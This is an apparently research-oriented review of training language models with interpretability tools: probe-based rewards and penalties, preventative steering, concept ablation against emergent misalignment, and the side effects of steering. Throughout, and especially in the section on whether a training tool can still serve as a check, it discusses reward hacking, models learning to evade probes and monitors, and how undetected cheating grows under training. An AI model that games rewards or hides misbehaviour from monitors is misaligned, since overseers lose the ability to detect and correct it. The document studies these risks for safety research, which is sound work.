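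It is therefore unremarkable that a probe still works after probe-based training, unless the same training without the probe would have damaged it. A working probe also doesn't settle whether the representation's meaning has changed. In the logic task, the model still distinguished derivable statements from underivable ones, but the distinction no longer led to the right verdict, which is a change of role on the account given earlier.

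### Ranking answers by toxicity

Wehner and Fritz included a comparison without a probe. They started from a version of Gemma-3-1B that had received no safety training. Their test prompts were all toxic online comments, and the model gave toxic answers to 23% of them. They then trained three copies of the model by DPO on pairs of its own answers, ranked by toxicity. A text classifier called RoBERTa ranked the answers for the first copy, a single probe ranked them for the second, and the average of ten probes ranked them for the third.

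| Ranking by | Toxic answers after training | AUROC, training probes | AUROC, held-out probes | AUROC, refitted probes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text classifier | 11% | none used | 0.866 | 0.770 |
| One probe | 14% | 0.977 | 0.938 | 0.926 |
| Ten probes | 15% | 0.987 | 0.994 | 0.992 |

All three copies became less toxic. Surprisingly, toxicity was easier to read from the models trained on probe rankings. The held-out probes are a reasonable test of this because Wehner and Fritz fitted each probe on a different set of 500 answers, and the resulting directions had an average cosine similarity of only 0.25. That is an angle of about 76 degrees between probes for the same concept in the same unchanged model, so a model that evades one probe may not evade another. This angle also supports the earlier caution about large turns between an old probe and a new one.

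Wehner and Fritz attribute this to the incentive, discussed earlier, to keep the feature. The model never receives the probe's score, so any such effect must come from the pairs the probe picks. A probe might pick pairs that differ more clearly along a direction the model already uses, which would let the model learn the preference with smaller changes to its weights. This version of the explanation is plausible, and measuring how far each copy's activations moved on a fixed set of texts could test it.

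There are other explanations that don't involve an incentive. The 0.770 is suspiciously low, since the old held-out probes scored 0.866 on the same model. A refitted linear probe could have chosen one of their directions, so with enough data it should have done at least as well. It probably had too few toxic answers to learn from. If Wehner and Fritz refitted their probes on 500 answers, as they had fitted the originals, a toxicity rate of 11% would have given each new probe about 55 toxic examples, compared with about 115 before training. The old probes show that the distinction was more readable than 0.770 implies, so the fairer comparison is 0.866 against 0.938 and 0.994.

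The three models also wrote different answers, and the probes read each model's activations while it was writing. RoBERTa ranked the answers for one of the copies and also labeled which answers were toxic in the evaluation. Training on its rankings should remove the answers it ranks as most toxic, so a larger share of the remaining toxic answers should be borderline. Suppose the original model writes 20 blatant insults and 3 borderline remarks per 100 answers. A probe ranks every blatant insult above every harmless answer but ranks the borderline remarks no better than chance. Its AUROC is (20 + 1.5)/23, or about 0.93. If training leaves 5 blatant insults and 6 borderline remarks, the AUROC falls to (5 + 3)/11, or about 0.73, even though the probe and the feature are the same.

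If this explanation is right, training on a probe's rankings should likewise leave the toxic answers that the probe misses, and the probes used for ranking should then do badly, but they scored 0.977 and 0.987. A change in the texts may therefore account for part of the gap, but probably not all of it. Running one stored set of answers through all three models would show how much of the gap comes from the texts. A fourth copy, trained on rankings from a different text classifier, would show whether ranking with probes makes the difference or whether the problem comes from using RoBERTa to both rank and grade.

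Chance could also explain much of the difference between conditions. Wehner and Fritz ran each condition once and describe their measurements as noisy. The incentive explanation doesn't obviously predict the 0.066 gap in refitted AUROC between one probe and ten. The toxicity rates come from 100 prompts, so the difference between 11% and 15% is four answers, with a standard error of nearly five.

### The same probes as a penalty

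The supervised half of the experiment used the loss L_LM + λ·p(h) given earlier. Training on the toxic comments without the penalty λ·p(h) raised the share of toxic answers from 22% to 38%. With a penalty from either one probe or ten, the share was 35%. That is three fewer toxic answers on 100 prompts, a difference that chance could easily produce.

Increasing the penalty's weight, λ, barely reduced toxicity. In a separate set of runs that cycled through ten probes, Wehner and Fritz set λ to 1, 10, 100 and 1,000, and the shares of toxic answers were 37%, 36%, 32% and 34%. If the penalty had been changing what the model wrote, a thousandfold increase would probably have had a larger effect.

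The probes' performance changed only a little. The probes chosen to supply the penalty had an AUROC of 0.974 after ordinary training, 0.942 when a single probe supplied the penalty, and 0.958 when ten did. Held-out probes fell from 0.957 to 0.947 with one probe and 0.943 with ten. Refitted probes scored 0.973 and 0.957, about the same as the 0.958 they reached without a penalty. The representation seems to have moved slightly, which hurt the penalised probe most. Wehner and Fritz think the penalty mainly lowered all the scores without changing their order, in which case moving the threshold would restore most of the accuracy.

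They conclude that preference training suits probes better than a differentiated penalty does. The results support this less clearly than they might seem to. Refitted probes scored above 0.92 in five of the six conditions, including ordinary supervised training with no probe. The exception was DPO with the text classifier. Most of the apparent advantage of ranking by probe comes from that single low score, so another group should try to reproduce that result first.

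### Comparing the connections directly

Neither experiment changed how the probe was connected to training while holding everything else fixed. A later Goodfire study, *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (Fel, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), comes closer. It used reinforcement learning to discourage reward hacking, in which a model earns reward by exploiting a flaw in the test instead of doing the task. The researchers tried letting the gradient flow through the probe's score, and also blocking the gradient so that the score acted only as a reward.

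Training with the probe could suppress the hacking while preserving honest performance on the task. But when the gradient flowed through the probe's score, the original probe became much worse at detecting hacking, and the researchers had to refit a linear probe to restore detection. When no gradient flowed through the score, the original probe stayed largely reliable across their experiments. The earlier derivation of the two gradient terms predicts this.

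Fel and colleagues also revisited the harmfulness setting of the September 2026 study. They took the difference between the average harmful and benign activations, read it from a frozen copy of the original model, and used it as a reward. At the same level of general usefulness, their models were less harmful than models trained with continuously updated probes, and concepts were easier to monitor afterwards. This is encouraging for frozen copies, but they may explain only part of the improvement, because the method also replaced a moving probe with a fixed direction and a differentiated penalty with a reward.

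Their account of how probes fail helps interpret all of these results. A concept can drift away from the probe's direction, disappear from the layer, or survive in a form that no linear probe can read, such as a relationship between two numbers whose averages are the same for both groups. Refitting a linear probe finds the concept in the first case but not in the other two, which only a more flexible probe can tell apart. Fel and colleagues found that refitted linear probes recovered the concept in most of their settings, so complete loss seems to have been uncommon.

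### A changed feature or a poor proxy

Sometimes training raises the probe's score without improving the behaviour. The reward may have changed what the feature means, but the feature may also have been a poor proxy from the start, one that correlated with the desired behaviour on the texts researchers had looked at but not on other texts.

A robotics experiment is the cleanest example of a poor proxy, because it involved no training. *When Internal Feedback Goodharts*, a study presented at the ICML machine-learning conference in 2026, used a sparse autoencoder to find features inside Octo-Base, a model that controls a robot. The features varied sensibly with the task and its stages, and in a small pilot they were associated with success. The researchers then had the model propose several short sequences of movements and chose the one with the highest reward based on these features. This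 gave much higher rewards than choosing at random.

The robot succeeded in one of four test episodes. Choosing at random and choosing by randomly selected features each also succeeded in one of four. The researchers' sampling procedure without reranking succeeded in three, and Octo-Base run normally succeeded in all four. Four episodes are too few to measure how much harm the reranking did. But the weights never changed, so the features kept their original meaning, and choosing by them still did no better in these episodes than choosing at random.

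When a model does train on a probe's score, one can separate the two explanations with a simple calculation. Let *X*₀ be the original model's answers and *X*₁ the trained model's. Let *s*₀ be the probe's average reading when the original model processes a set of answers, and *s*₁ the reading when the trained model does. The total change is

*s*₁(*X*₁) − *s*₀(*X*₀) = [*s*₀(*X*₁) − *s*₀(*X*₀)] + [*s*₁(*X*₁) − *s*₀(*X*₁)].

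The first bracket compares the original model's encodings of the old and new answers, so it measures only the change in writing. The second compares the two models' encodings of the same new answers, so it measures representation drift.

A Stanford student project on sycophancy rewarded a model for answering questions correctly when the user had stated a wrong answer, and subtracted two penalties. One was another language model's rating of how far the answer deferred to the user. The other was the reading along a sycophancy direction, taken from the original model. After training, the reading had fallen by 2.76, more than one standard deviation, but the deference rating had not changed significantly. The first bracket accounts for 2.01 of the fall and the second for 0.75.

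Most of the fall was therefore a proxy failure. The model learned to write answers that the original model would also have encoded as less sycophantic, although the other language model rated them about as deferential as before. The remaining 0.75 arose even though the reward never read the trained model's activations. When the reward used only the rating, the corresponding difference was about 0.03. This pattern would be expected if the weights that changed the writing also feed the feature. But it comes from a single run, and it isn't yet evidence of a change in meaning. If every answer's reading fell by 0.75, the feature has only shifted by a constant. A much larger fall for some kinds of sycophancy than for others would be evidence of a change in scope.

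Even the first bracket is open to argument, because a probe can be accurate on everything the original model usually writes and wrong about the unusual answers that training finds. One could say that the direction never meant "sycophantic", or that it did but misrepresented those answers. Harding's test for error applies here too. If an experimenter sets the activation for those answers to the sycophantic value and the original model then treats them as sycophantic, the direction probably had the intended meaning and missed some cases.

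### Can a tool used in training still serve as a check?

A developer who rewards a model with a probe may later want to use that probe, or a similar one, to check whether the model is safe. Eliezer Yudkowsky gave the classic objection in *AGI Ruin*, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's 2022 list of reasons to expect advanced AI to be catastrophic. He argued that training against a detector of unaligned thoughts partly favours more aligned thoughts and partly favours unaligned thoughts that are harder to detect. Several experiments have since found that models can learn to evade the monitors used in their training.

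*The Future of Aligning Deep Learning systems*, a post from March 2026, accepts the objection but argues that how much training strengthens honesty rather than undetected cheating depends on the method. Suppose a model cheats on half of its attempts and a probe catches 99% of the cheating. Of 1,000 attempts, 500 are honest, 495 are caught cheats and 5 are uncaught cheats. About 99% of the unpenalised attempts are honest, so a reward based on the probe will at first strengthen honesty almost exclusively. Sending the gradient through the probe loses this advantage, because rotating one representation is much easier than changing a complicated behaviour.

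This argument is good for the start of training but weaker for the end, because uncaught cheating usually earns more reward than honest work. Suppose a caught cheat earns 0, an honest attempt 0.6 and an uncaught cheat 1. By the formula for the best policy under a KL penalty, with β = 0.1, uncaught cheats would grow from 0.5% of attempts to about 35%. With β = 0.05, they would reach 97%. If they earned no more than honest attempts, they would reach only about 1%. So the outcome depends on the probe's accuracy, how much reward undetected cheating gains, and how long and how hard the developer trains.

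Steven Byrnes's *In (highly contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop ML training* (2026) agrees with Yudkowsky about language models but describes a possible exception. In his picture of the human brain, beliefs and desires are separate and are learned in different ways, so a reward can depend on what a person believes, such as that a friend is suffering, without directly changing that belief. Running the probe on a frozen copy of a language model achieves something similar, because training never changes the network that the probe reads. Byrnes later added a correction that applies to both cases. If the system happens to try a form of deception that the probe misses, the reward will make that deception more common.

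Zvi Mowshowitz turned the objection into a rule in 2025 on the blog thezvi, arguing that developers should train a model only on its final outputs. He called training on interpretability tools "The Most Forbidden Technique" because developers use these tools to detect misbehavior. He argued that training on them teaches the model to defeat them, so developers can no longer see its reasoning when that matters most.

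In *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training*, Neel Nanda replies that this holds internal readings to an unusually strict standard. He argues that all training optimises some imperfect proxy for good behaviour, and nobody objects when the proxy is a score for outputs. A commenter answered that after training on outputs, a developer can still check the model's written reasoning and then its activations, but after training on activations, there is nothing left to check. Nanda responded that there are many tools for reading activations. Non-linear probes, activation oracles or probes for other concepts might still work even if training breaks linear probes.

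Goodfire has proposed a way to use this variety. Developers would use tools that need little compute, such as sparse autoencoders, during training and save slower, more flexible ones, such as activation oracles and automated interpretability agents, for a final test. The company concedes that the plan is hypothetical and that tools based on the same assumptions about how models store information may fail together. Activation oracles can also have blind spots, as the guessing-game experiment showed. The case for dividing the tools this way would be stronger if someone trained a model hard against one kind of tool and then found that a very different kind could still detect a problem they had planted.

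Nanda also questions how much there is to lose, since he doesn't yet trust any lie detector that reads activations and regards the use of interpretability in developers' safety reports as experimental. This fairly describes the tools he had in mind, but the argument gets weaker as the tools improve, and someone who expects them to become important will want to protect them now.

Another disagreement is about the burden of proof. One commenter expects AI companies to adopt any useful technique unless somebody has already shown that it hides problems, and thinks companies should first have to show that it doesn't. Nanda replies that outside researchers could easily run the necessary experiments, which he sees as a reason to do more of this research. He adds that, besides a broken probe, researchers would have to show either that the training had failed to fix the behaviour or that the probe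 had been useful for something important. The two positions are compatible, since one can favour the research and still want companies to wait for its results.

Nanda noted in the same discussion that a reward model with a linear output layer is basically a probe on a network's final activations. Developers have already used such reward models, and he suggested that nothing very bad had happened to interpretability as a result. But a reward model is normally a separate network, so this history mostly supports using a frozen copy. It is weak evidence about rewards that read the trained model's own activations, and weaker still about gradients that pass through those activations.

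The post *Don't you mean the most conditionally forbidden technique* proposes a compromise. It argues that a model trained on interpretability tools deserves no more trust than the version from before that training, and that developers should run their evaluations on the earlier version and make it as widely available as the new one. Evaluating the earlier version can't reveal a problem that arises later, but keeping it available would let outside researchers give the same texts to both versions and measure how much of any change in a probe's reading comes from what the model writes and how much from how it encodes text.

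## Adding or removing a feature while the model trains

A developer can also change a feature while the model trains, without changing the loss, by adding the feature's direction to the activations or removing it from them. Researchers developed both methods for training data from which a model learns something useful along with something unwanted, and often test them on emergent misalignment.

### Emergent misalignment

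In 2025, Betley and other researchers fine-tuned a chat model on 6,000 examples of insecure code, as Nadaf (2026) recounts in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*. The model began to praise dictators and recommend crimes when asked questions unrelated to code. It gave misaligned answers 20% of the time on eight selected questions and 6% of the time on 48 chosen in advance. When the training data presented the same code as material for a security course, most of the effect disappeared, so the code alone can't explain the misalignment.

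One explanation is that the model infers from the data what kind of person is writing, and then writes as that kind of person on every subject. Another is that the weights that help it write insecure code also happen to affect other behaviour. The first explanation suggests intervening on a feature that represents the kind of person writing.

Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, found this well-known effect consistently in only 2 of 12 open models. It appeared late, after the models had nearly finished learning the narrow task, and stopping training early often prevented it.

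### Supplying the trait in advance

Runjin Chen, Andy Arditi and others introduced preventative steering in *Persona Vectors* (2025). Their vector *v* for a trait such as "evil" is the difference of averages between answers that show the trait and answers that show its opposite. During fine-tuning, the developer replaces the activation *h* at a chosen layer with

*h* + ε*v*,

where ε sets the strength. After training, the developer stops adding the vector. It seems odd to prevent a trait by adding it, but as *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains, the model then doesn't need to shift in that direction to fit the data.

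Suppose the weights produce a reading *a* for the trait, *a* starts at 0, and a reading of 3 fits the data best. If the loss is ½(*a* − 3)², its gradient at the start is −3, and training raises *a* to 3. If the developer instead adds a vector that raises the reading by 3 during training, the loss becomes ½(*a* + 3 − 3)². This loss and its gradient are both 0 at the start, so *a* stays at 0, and the trait is absent once the developer removes the vector.

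A penalty can give almost the same value of *a*. With the loss ½(*a* − 3)² + ½·9·*a*², training settles at *a* = 0.3. But the data still push *a* upwards with a force of 2.7, and the penalty pushes it down with equal force. This matters if the model can also produce the trait through a second number, *b*, that the penalty doesn't read. Suppose the data depend on *a* + *b*. Training can then bring both terms of the loss to 0 by setting *a* to 0 and *b* to 3, so the model learns the whole trait while the reading is 0. With the added vector, the loss is ½(*a* + *b* + 3 − 3)², so the data don't push *a* or *b* away from 0.

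The vector's strength has to match the data. In the version with only *a*, a vector of 1 leaves the weights to learn the other 2. A vector of 5 is too strong, so training lowers *a* to −2 to compensate, and the reading ends up below its starting point once the vector is removed.

In *Anatomy of Post-Training*, Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026) apply the same idea to training on preferences. If the reward favours overconfident answers, steering can make those answers more likely before the weights change, so the model has less of the preference to learn. When the researchers planted traits such as overconfidence in 5% of the training prompts, steering during training substantially reduced how much of these traits Llama-3.1-8B learned, though the reduction varied by trait.

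### How well it works and what it costs

In *Shifting the Gradient*, Grant, Gillioz and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on answers full of malicious advice. Another language model scored how evil the trained model's answers were, from 0 to 100. Without a defence, the score was 91.7. Preventative steering lowered it to 33.3 at strength 2 and to 2.8 at strength 9. The effect depended on which vector was used. A random vector of the same length left 98% of the trait, and a sycophancy vector left 95%.

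To see whether the method blocks only the trait, they rewrote the evil answers in capital letters, a harmless habit that the model should still learn. Without the method, the model wrote 99% of its letters as capitals. With it, the share fell to 51% at strength 2 and 12% at strength 3. Settings that nearly eliminate the trait therefore also stop the model from learning much else in the same data, which the example with *a* and *b* doesn't predict.

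Preventative steering worked better with other training data. *Follow-up experiments on preventative steering*, by the *Persona Vectors* team, taught the same model 1,000 recent facts, which also made it hallucinate more. Ordinary fine-tuning raised its accuracy on the new facts from about 6% to 93%. With enough preventative steering to return hallucination to its original level, accuracy was 79%, and scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, stayed about the same. Subtracting the vector from the finished model instead cut accuracy to 37%.

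Preventative steering is much less effective when the training answers are themselves hallucinations. Grant and colleagues' hallucination score fell only from 99.3 to 86.0. *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering* (Tang, Murillo and colleagues, 2026) also found modest reductions, with at least 70% of the trait left on each of three models. But the same vector greatly reduced the share of harmful requests in the HarmBench collection that succeeded, from 72% to 4% on Qwen2.5-7B and from 91% to 6% on Qwen2.5-14B. MMLU scores moved by about two points at most, so a developer who checked only general ability and the target trait would have missed this change.

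Part of the explanation is that training on the hallucinated answers without the vector made the models much more compliant, and the vector may have prevented that. The vector is also probably entangled with refusal. It comes from contrasting answers that make things up with answers that admit ignorance, so it may partly encode a willingness to answer at all. The hallucination vector's side effect was mostly welcome. With the sycophancy vector, the changes were smaller and their direction varied across safety tests. On Llama-3.1-8B, the HarmBench success rate rose from 8.2% to 11.9%. Tang and colleagues ran each setting once, so changes of that size could be noise.

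### Taking the concept away

Concept ablation fine-tuning, which Casademunt and others introduced in 2025, does the reverse. If *u* is an unwanted direction of length 1, every forward pass during training replaces *h* with

*h* − (*h*·*u*)*u*.

Later layers then receive nothing along *u*, and no gradient flows back along it. In the two-number example, this deletes *a* and leaves the loss ½(*b* − 3)². The pressure to fit the data is unchanged, so *b* rises to 3. Unlike an added vector, ablation therefore doesn't relieve the pressure to learn the trait. It can work only if the remaining ways of fitting the data are ones the developer wants, such as learning to write insecure code without becoming malicious in general. Neel Nanda, one of the method's inventors, makes this argument in *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training* and reports that the method "seems to somewhat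 work".

To find directions to remove from Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, Nadaf ran the model before fine-tuning on identical answers after two different prompts, one describing the speaker as reckless and the other as careful. Because the answers were identical, the difference in activations reflected how the model represented the speaker. Projecting these directions out during fine-tuning cut broad misalignment from 27.7% of answers to 0.0%, while projecting out the same number of random directions had no effect. But the model also failed to learn the narrow behaviour in the training data. It seems to have needed the directions to learn both, so the experiment is strong evidence that they matter, but only weak evidence that ablation can prevent broad misalignment without also blocking the narrow behaviour.

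Applying the projection to the weight gradient alone, with the activations left intact, had no effect (26.6% against 26.7%). Grant and colleagues found much the same when they removed the evil component from the gradient at every layer, with an evil score of 89.6 compared with 90.0 without the change. This supports Goodfire's warning about deleting the "pirate" direction from every gradient. An ablation in the forward pass is harder to get around because later layers can't use the feature even if other updates strengthen it.

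The effect of ablation depends heavily on which direction is removed. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) used concept ablation to try to remove the biases that narrow training leaves in a model's activations, but reduced them only modestly. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) took a model trained on bad medical advice and ablated a direction found in a sibling model trained on insecure code, which increased misalignment. Ablating the medical model's own direction reduced it, so the misalignment direction may differ between datasets.

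### A penalty that worked until training went on

Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026), in *BLOCK-EM*, tested a penalty meant to reduce emergent misalignment. They used a sparse autoencoder to find 20 features in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that could both cause and suppress misaligned answers. They then fine-tuned the model to give bad financial advice, and penalised it whenever one of those features was further in the harmful direction than in a frozen copy of the original model. A strong penalty cut misalignment on unrelated questions from 40% to 2.8%, but 12% of the answers were incoherent. A milder penalty removed 93% of the misalignment and added 2.7 percentage points of incoherence, averaged over six kinds of bad training data.

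After one pass through the data, the penalty gave a better trade-off between safety and learning the task than preventative steering did. With further passes, misalignment gradually returned, even under a strong penalty. Freezing all the layers after the penalised one didn't prevent this. But the misalignment disappeared when the researchers replaced the penalised layer's activations with the original model's as the model wrote its answer, so the harmful signal was present at that layer. A new search found other features there that could produce it, and penalising those as well kept misalignment lower. This resembles the example in which *b* takes over from *a*.

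Ustaomeroglu and Qu also considered whether the penalised features had changed meaning. They thought this less likely, partly because the sparse autoencoder could still reconstruct the model's activations. This is weak evidence, because good reconstruction doesn't show that each feature still responds to the same texts or has the same effects.

Adding a vector should make this kind of return less likely by reducing the pressure that causes it. In Grant and colleagues' runs, the evil score rose early and then stayed level for three passes through the data. But they used a different model and different data, and nobody seems to have compared the two methods directly for that long.

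### How the weights compensate

Grant and colleagues ran the evil training texts through the finished models with no vector added. Compared with the original model, the undefended model's activations lay 5.7 units further along the evil vector, and those of the model trained with the vector at strength 2 lay 7.0 units in the opposite direction. The steered model's weights had compensated for the vector, as they do in the example where the vector is 5 and fitting the data requires only 3. This doesn't fit the simple account of preventative steering, in which the vector supplies the shift needed to fit the data and the weights don't change.

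Their other results fit this explanation. Before training, adding the vector lowered the loss on evil text only up to a strength of 1, with the minimum at 0.75, so a strength of 2 supplied too much. Steering also made the gradient push activations away from the evil vector instead of towards it. When the researchers forced this reversal without adding the vector, the evil score after one pass was 0.5 instead of 90.0. But the reversal isn't the whole mechanism, because removing the reversed component of the gradient during preventative steering only weakened the defence.

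Compensation also explains why the method can remove a trait that a model already has. Grant and colleagues took a model they had already made evil and repeated the same training on it. Its score ended 61 points lower with the vector than without it. If the vector only removed the pressure on the weights to change, the old trait should have stayed. Similarly, *Persona Vectors* reports that preventative steering during training on harmless medical data lowered sycophancy and hallucination from their ordinary levels to about zero.

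Weights don't always compensate in this way. In *Steering Vectors as a Training Signal in LLM Post-Training*, Chen, Vyas and colleagues (2026) steered models towards reference answers while training them, mostly on mathematics. Ordinary training moved the activations along the steering vector, but training with the vector moved them almost at right angles to it (a cosine of about −0.05). Adding the vector again after that training made the model worse. Their vector seems to have supplied roughly the change needed to fit the data, whereas the evil vector at strength 2 supplied much more than was needed.

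### Does the direction still detect and cause the trait?

None of these 2026 follow-ups reports how well the original vector separates evil text from ordinary text after preventative steering. Grant and colleagues measured the drop of 7.0 units only on evil text, and ordinary text may have dropped just as far, which would leave the separation intact. Such a uniform shift seems more likely than a loss of the distinction, because steering adds the same amount to every token and a constant offset is the simplest way to cancel it, but this is a guess.

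Some indirect evidence suggests that the direction can still cause the trait. The model learned during training to predict evil text with the vector added, so adding it again would probably bring the trait back. One could test whether the direction's role has changed by adding the vector at increasing strengths to both the original and the trained model. If the trained model becomes equally evil with a fixed extra amount of the vector, the weights have only offset the reading. If it never becomes equally evil, later layers no longer respond to the direction as they did.

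Later fine-tuning on similar data without the vector might also undo the protection quickly, because with the vector removed, the gradient on evil text pointed towards the trait more strongly in the trained model than in the original (a cosine of 0.031 against 0.012).

### Is this training on interpretability tools?

Nanda counts adding a vector and ablating a concept as uses of model internals in training, so anyone who accepts Mowshowitz's rule against such training should object to both. The usual reply is that no part of the loss rewards the model for changing a probe's reading. This is a good reply for preventative steering, because encoding the trait in a form that the vector misses does not lower the loss. It is weaker for ablation, because if the trait still helps the model fit the training data, encoding it outside the ablated direction lowers the loss, even though no probe is involved.

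A reading can also change without being rewarded. At strength 2, Grant and colleagues' defended model still had an evil score of 33.3, while the original model hardly ever gives evil answers. Yet the defended model's activations on evil text lay further from the evil vector than the original model's did. If the same shift occurs when the model writes its own answers, a monitor with a threshold set on the original model would rate the defended model as safer.

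## Steering a finished model and its side effects

In preventative steering, the weights adjust to the vector during training, so the model stays different after the developer removes it. A developer can instead leave training unchanged and add the vector only when people use the finished model. The weights then stay fixed, and switching the vector off restores the original model, including whatever it had learned about toxicity. But while the vector is on, the later layers receive activations that the earlier layers didn't produce, and they may respond in unintended ways.

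Steering adds α*v* to the activation *h* at a chosen layer, where *v* is a direction and α sets the strength. Ablation removes the activation's component along a direction, as in concept ablation fine-tuning. Researchers also use both operations to test what role a feature plays, so a side effect can mislead them about that role.

### False readings without new meanings

Adding a steering vector α*v* at a layer changes the score of a linear probe with weights *w* at that layer by α(*w*·*v*) for every text. In the probe's scores alone, this resembles a shifted offset. Ablating the direction *w* gives every text the same score, which resembles the loss of a distinction. But neither intervention changes what the model has learned.

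Steering a feature is better described as making it wrong than as changing what it means. Suppose someone raises the toxicity reading on an apology, and the model then scolds the writer for being abusive. The later layers still treat a high reading as a sign of toxicity, so the feature still means "toxic" and misrepresents the apology. Harding's test for error depends on the possibility of such misrepresentation. The steered model's odd behaviour is therefore evidence about what the feature meant before steering, provided that the behaviour comes from that feature and not from something else the steering vector disturbed.

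### Where side effects come from

A steering vector can disturb other features because they overlap with the intended one. Suppose later layers read toxicity along (1, 0) and informality along (0.3, 0.95). Adding 4 × (1, 0) raises the toxicity reading by 4 and the informality reading by 1.2, even though (1, 0) is the correct direction for toxicity. *Safety Cost of Steering Vectors Is Separable and Reducible* (2026) reports a likely case in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, where a vector for concise answers made the model more vulnerable to attacks that try to draw out harmful answers. Conciseness seems to have little to do with safety. A corrected version of the vector kept the intended effect, so at least some of this overlap was avoidable.

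The vector may also be a poor estimate of the intended direction. If the toxic examples used to compute it are shorter than the harmless ones, the difference of averages will partly reflect length, and steering with it will shorten the model's answers. If the toxicity feature itself is unrelated to length, better examples would remove this side effect.

Finally, a strong push can take activations outside the range that later layers learned to handle. For example, if a layer's activations usually have a length of about 5, adding (9, 0) to (3, 4) gives (12, 4), which has a length of about 12.6. *Why Steering Works* (2026) assumes that activations lie near a limited set of patterns and that later layers decode them less reliably the further a push moves them from those patterns. If this is right, it would explain why strongly steered models write nonsense. *Minimizing Collateral Damage in Activation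 Steering* (2026) therefore keeps the activation's length fixed and looks for the least disruptive change that still turns it far enough towards the chosen direction.

Controls can help distinguish these causes. If the problem is distance from the normal range, a random vector of the same length should do similar damage. If two good estimates of the same concept have different side effects, at least one of them probably includes something extra. A side effect that remains after both checks probably comes from overlap, or it may be a consequence of the intended change. For example, a concise answer explains less, which isn't a defect in the model's representation of conciseness.

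### Directions for reading and directions for causing

A direction can be excellent for detecting a concept and poor for producing it. Suppose an activation has two numbers. The first is higher by 1, on average, for toxic texts than for harmless ones, but it also rises when a text is about violence. The second rises with violence alone, and its average is the same for toxic and harmless texts. The difference between the classes is then (1, 0). Let the covariance within each class, which records how the two numbers vary together, be

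Σ = [[1, 0.8], [0.8, 1]].

If both classes follow bell curves with this covariance, the best linear probe uses the direction Σ⁻¹(1, 0), which is proportional to (1, −0.8). This discriminant direction lies about 39 degrees from the class difference. Subtracting 0.8 times the second number cancels most of the variation that violence causes in the first. The AUROC is 0.88 along this direction and 0.76 along (1, 0).

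Suppose someone steers along (1, −0.8) to make the model's text more toxic. This raises the first number but also lowers the second, so the text may become less violent, even though toxic and harmless texts don't differ in violence on average. The second number helps the probe correct for violence, but changing it doesn't make the text more toxic. A researcher who has only the probe can undo the correction by multiplying the probe's direction by the covariance. This gives Σ(1, −0.8) = (0.36, 0), which points along the class difference again.

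Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, tested whether real models behave like this. They used three chat models with 8 to 12 billion parameters and two concepts, truthfulness and sentiment. For each model and concept they computed a family of directions

*w*(λ) ∝ (Σ + λ*I*)⁻¹Δμ,

where Δμ is the difference between the class averages and *I* is the identity matrix. A small λ gives a direction close to the discriminant, and a large one gives a direction close to Δμ. In the toy example, λ = 1 gives (1, −0.4), about 22 degrees from the class difference, and λ = 10 brings the angle down to about 4 degrees.

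Sadeghi and Becker adjusted the push along each direction until it changed the model's predictions on neutral sentences by the same amount, measured by KL divergence. Otherwise a direction could look effective just because it disturbed the model more. They then measured how far each push moved the model towards true answers over false ones, or towards positive words over negative ones.

Probing worked best when λ was small, near the average variance within a class, with an AUROC of 0.96 to 0.98. Probing along Δμ lowered the AUROC to between 0.60 and 0.89. Steering worked best when λ was 10 to 316 times as large as the best value for probing, which gave directions much closer to Δμ. In 59 of 60 combinations of layer, model and concept, the best steering direction was at least as close to Δμ as the best probing direction.

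For truthfulness, a direction near the best probe had only 21% to 64% of the effect of Δμ. The best probes for sentiment, however, steered about as well as Δμ, and some directions between the probes and Δμ were 27% to 56% better. Much of that advantage came from estimating the directions on full reviews and then steering on shorter prompts. When Sadeghi and Becker used the same texts for both, the advantage disappeared in two models and shrank in the third.

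A simple calculation predicted where steering would work best in all six combinations of model and concept. It assumes that only the part of the push along Δμ affects behaviour. At the probe end of the family, the cosine with Δμ was only 0.25 to 0.46, so most of the push was in other directions. A push along the probe could be 1.3 to 1.5 times as strong within the side-effect limit, but that didn't make up for the smaller part along Δμ.

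This may help explain why Wehner and Fritz's differentiated penalty barely reduced toxicity, since a direction that is good for reading a concept can have little influence on the output. The link is a conjecture, however, because Sadeghi and Becker trained nothing and kept their pushes small. Their results are also another reason to run causal tests with the difference of averages as well as the probe's coefficients, because a push along a good probe could fail even though the model uses the concept.

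Reading and steering also gave different results when Sadeghi and Becker used a linear map fitted on neutral text to carry directions from one model to another. A transferred probe kept 81% to 91% of its above-chance AUROC, while a transferred Δμ kept 44% to 93% of its steering effect and did worse than the probe in 11 of 12 comparisons. The map may be partly responsible, since it fitted the concept texts less well than neutral ones. But even if an old probe still works on a changed model, as Tsatsos's probes did, the old steering vector may not.

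### How much else changes

In an early study from October 2024, Anthropic steered Claude 3 Sonnet with 29 features related to social bias and measured the effects with two tests of capability and two tests of bias, covering 11 types of bias. Steering could reduce some biases, but it also somewhat lowered the model's general performance. It worked best within a limited range of strengths that Anthropic called the "sweet spot".

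Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2025), in *SteeringSafety*, an expanded version of a benchmark first called SteeringControl, looked for side effects on a wider range of behaviours. They applied five steering methods to Gemma-2-2B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B, with the aim of suppressing refusal, reducing two kinds of hallucination or reducing two kinds of bias. They then tested each steered model on 18 datasets and summarised the unintended changes as

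entanglement = √( average of (score after steering − score before)² ),

taken over the datasets outside the target area. Squaring means that gains and losses both count and don't cancel.

Reasoning hardly changed, with entanglement below 2% in every case. The largest changes were in social behaviours, such as sycophancy and encouraging users to keep talking, and in moral and political judgements, where entanglement exceeded 10% on Llama and reached about 5% on the other two models. In the worst cases, a social behaviour worsened by 76% and accuracy on commonsense morality fell by 26%. Steering against hallucination moved political answers by as much as 25% to the right in one model and 28% to the left in another. These are extremes from a large set of comparisons, not typical results.

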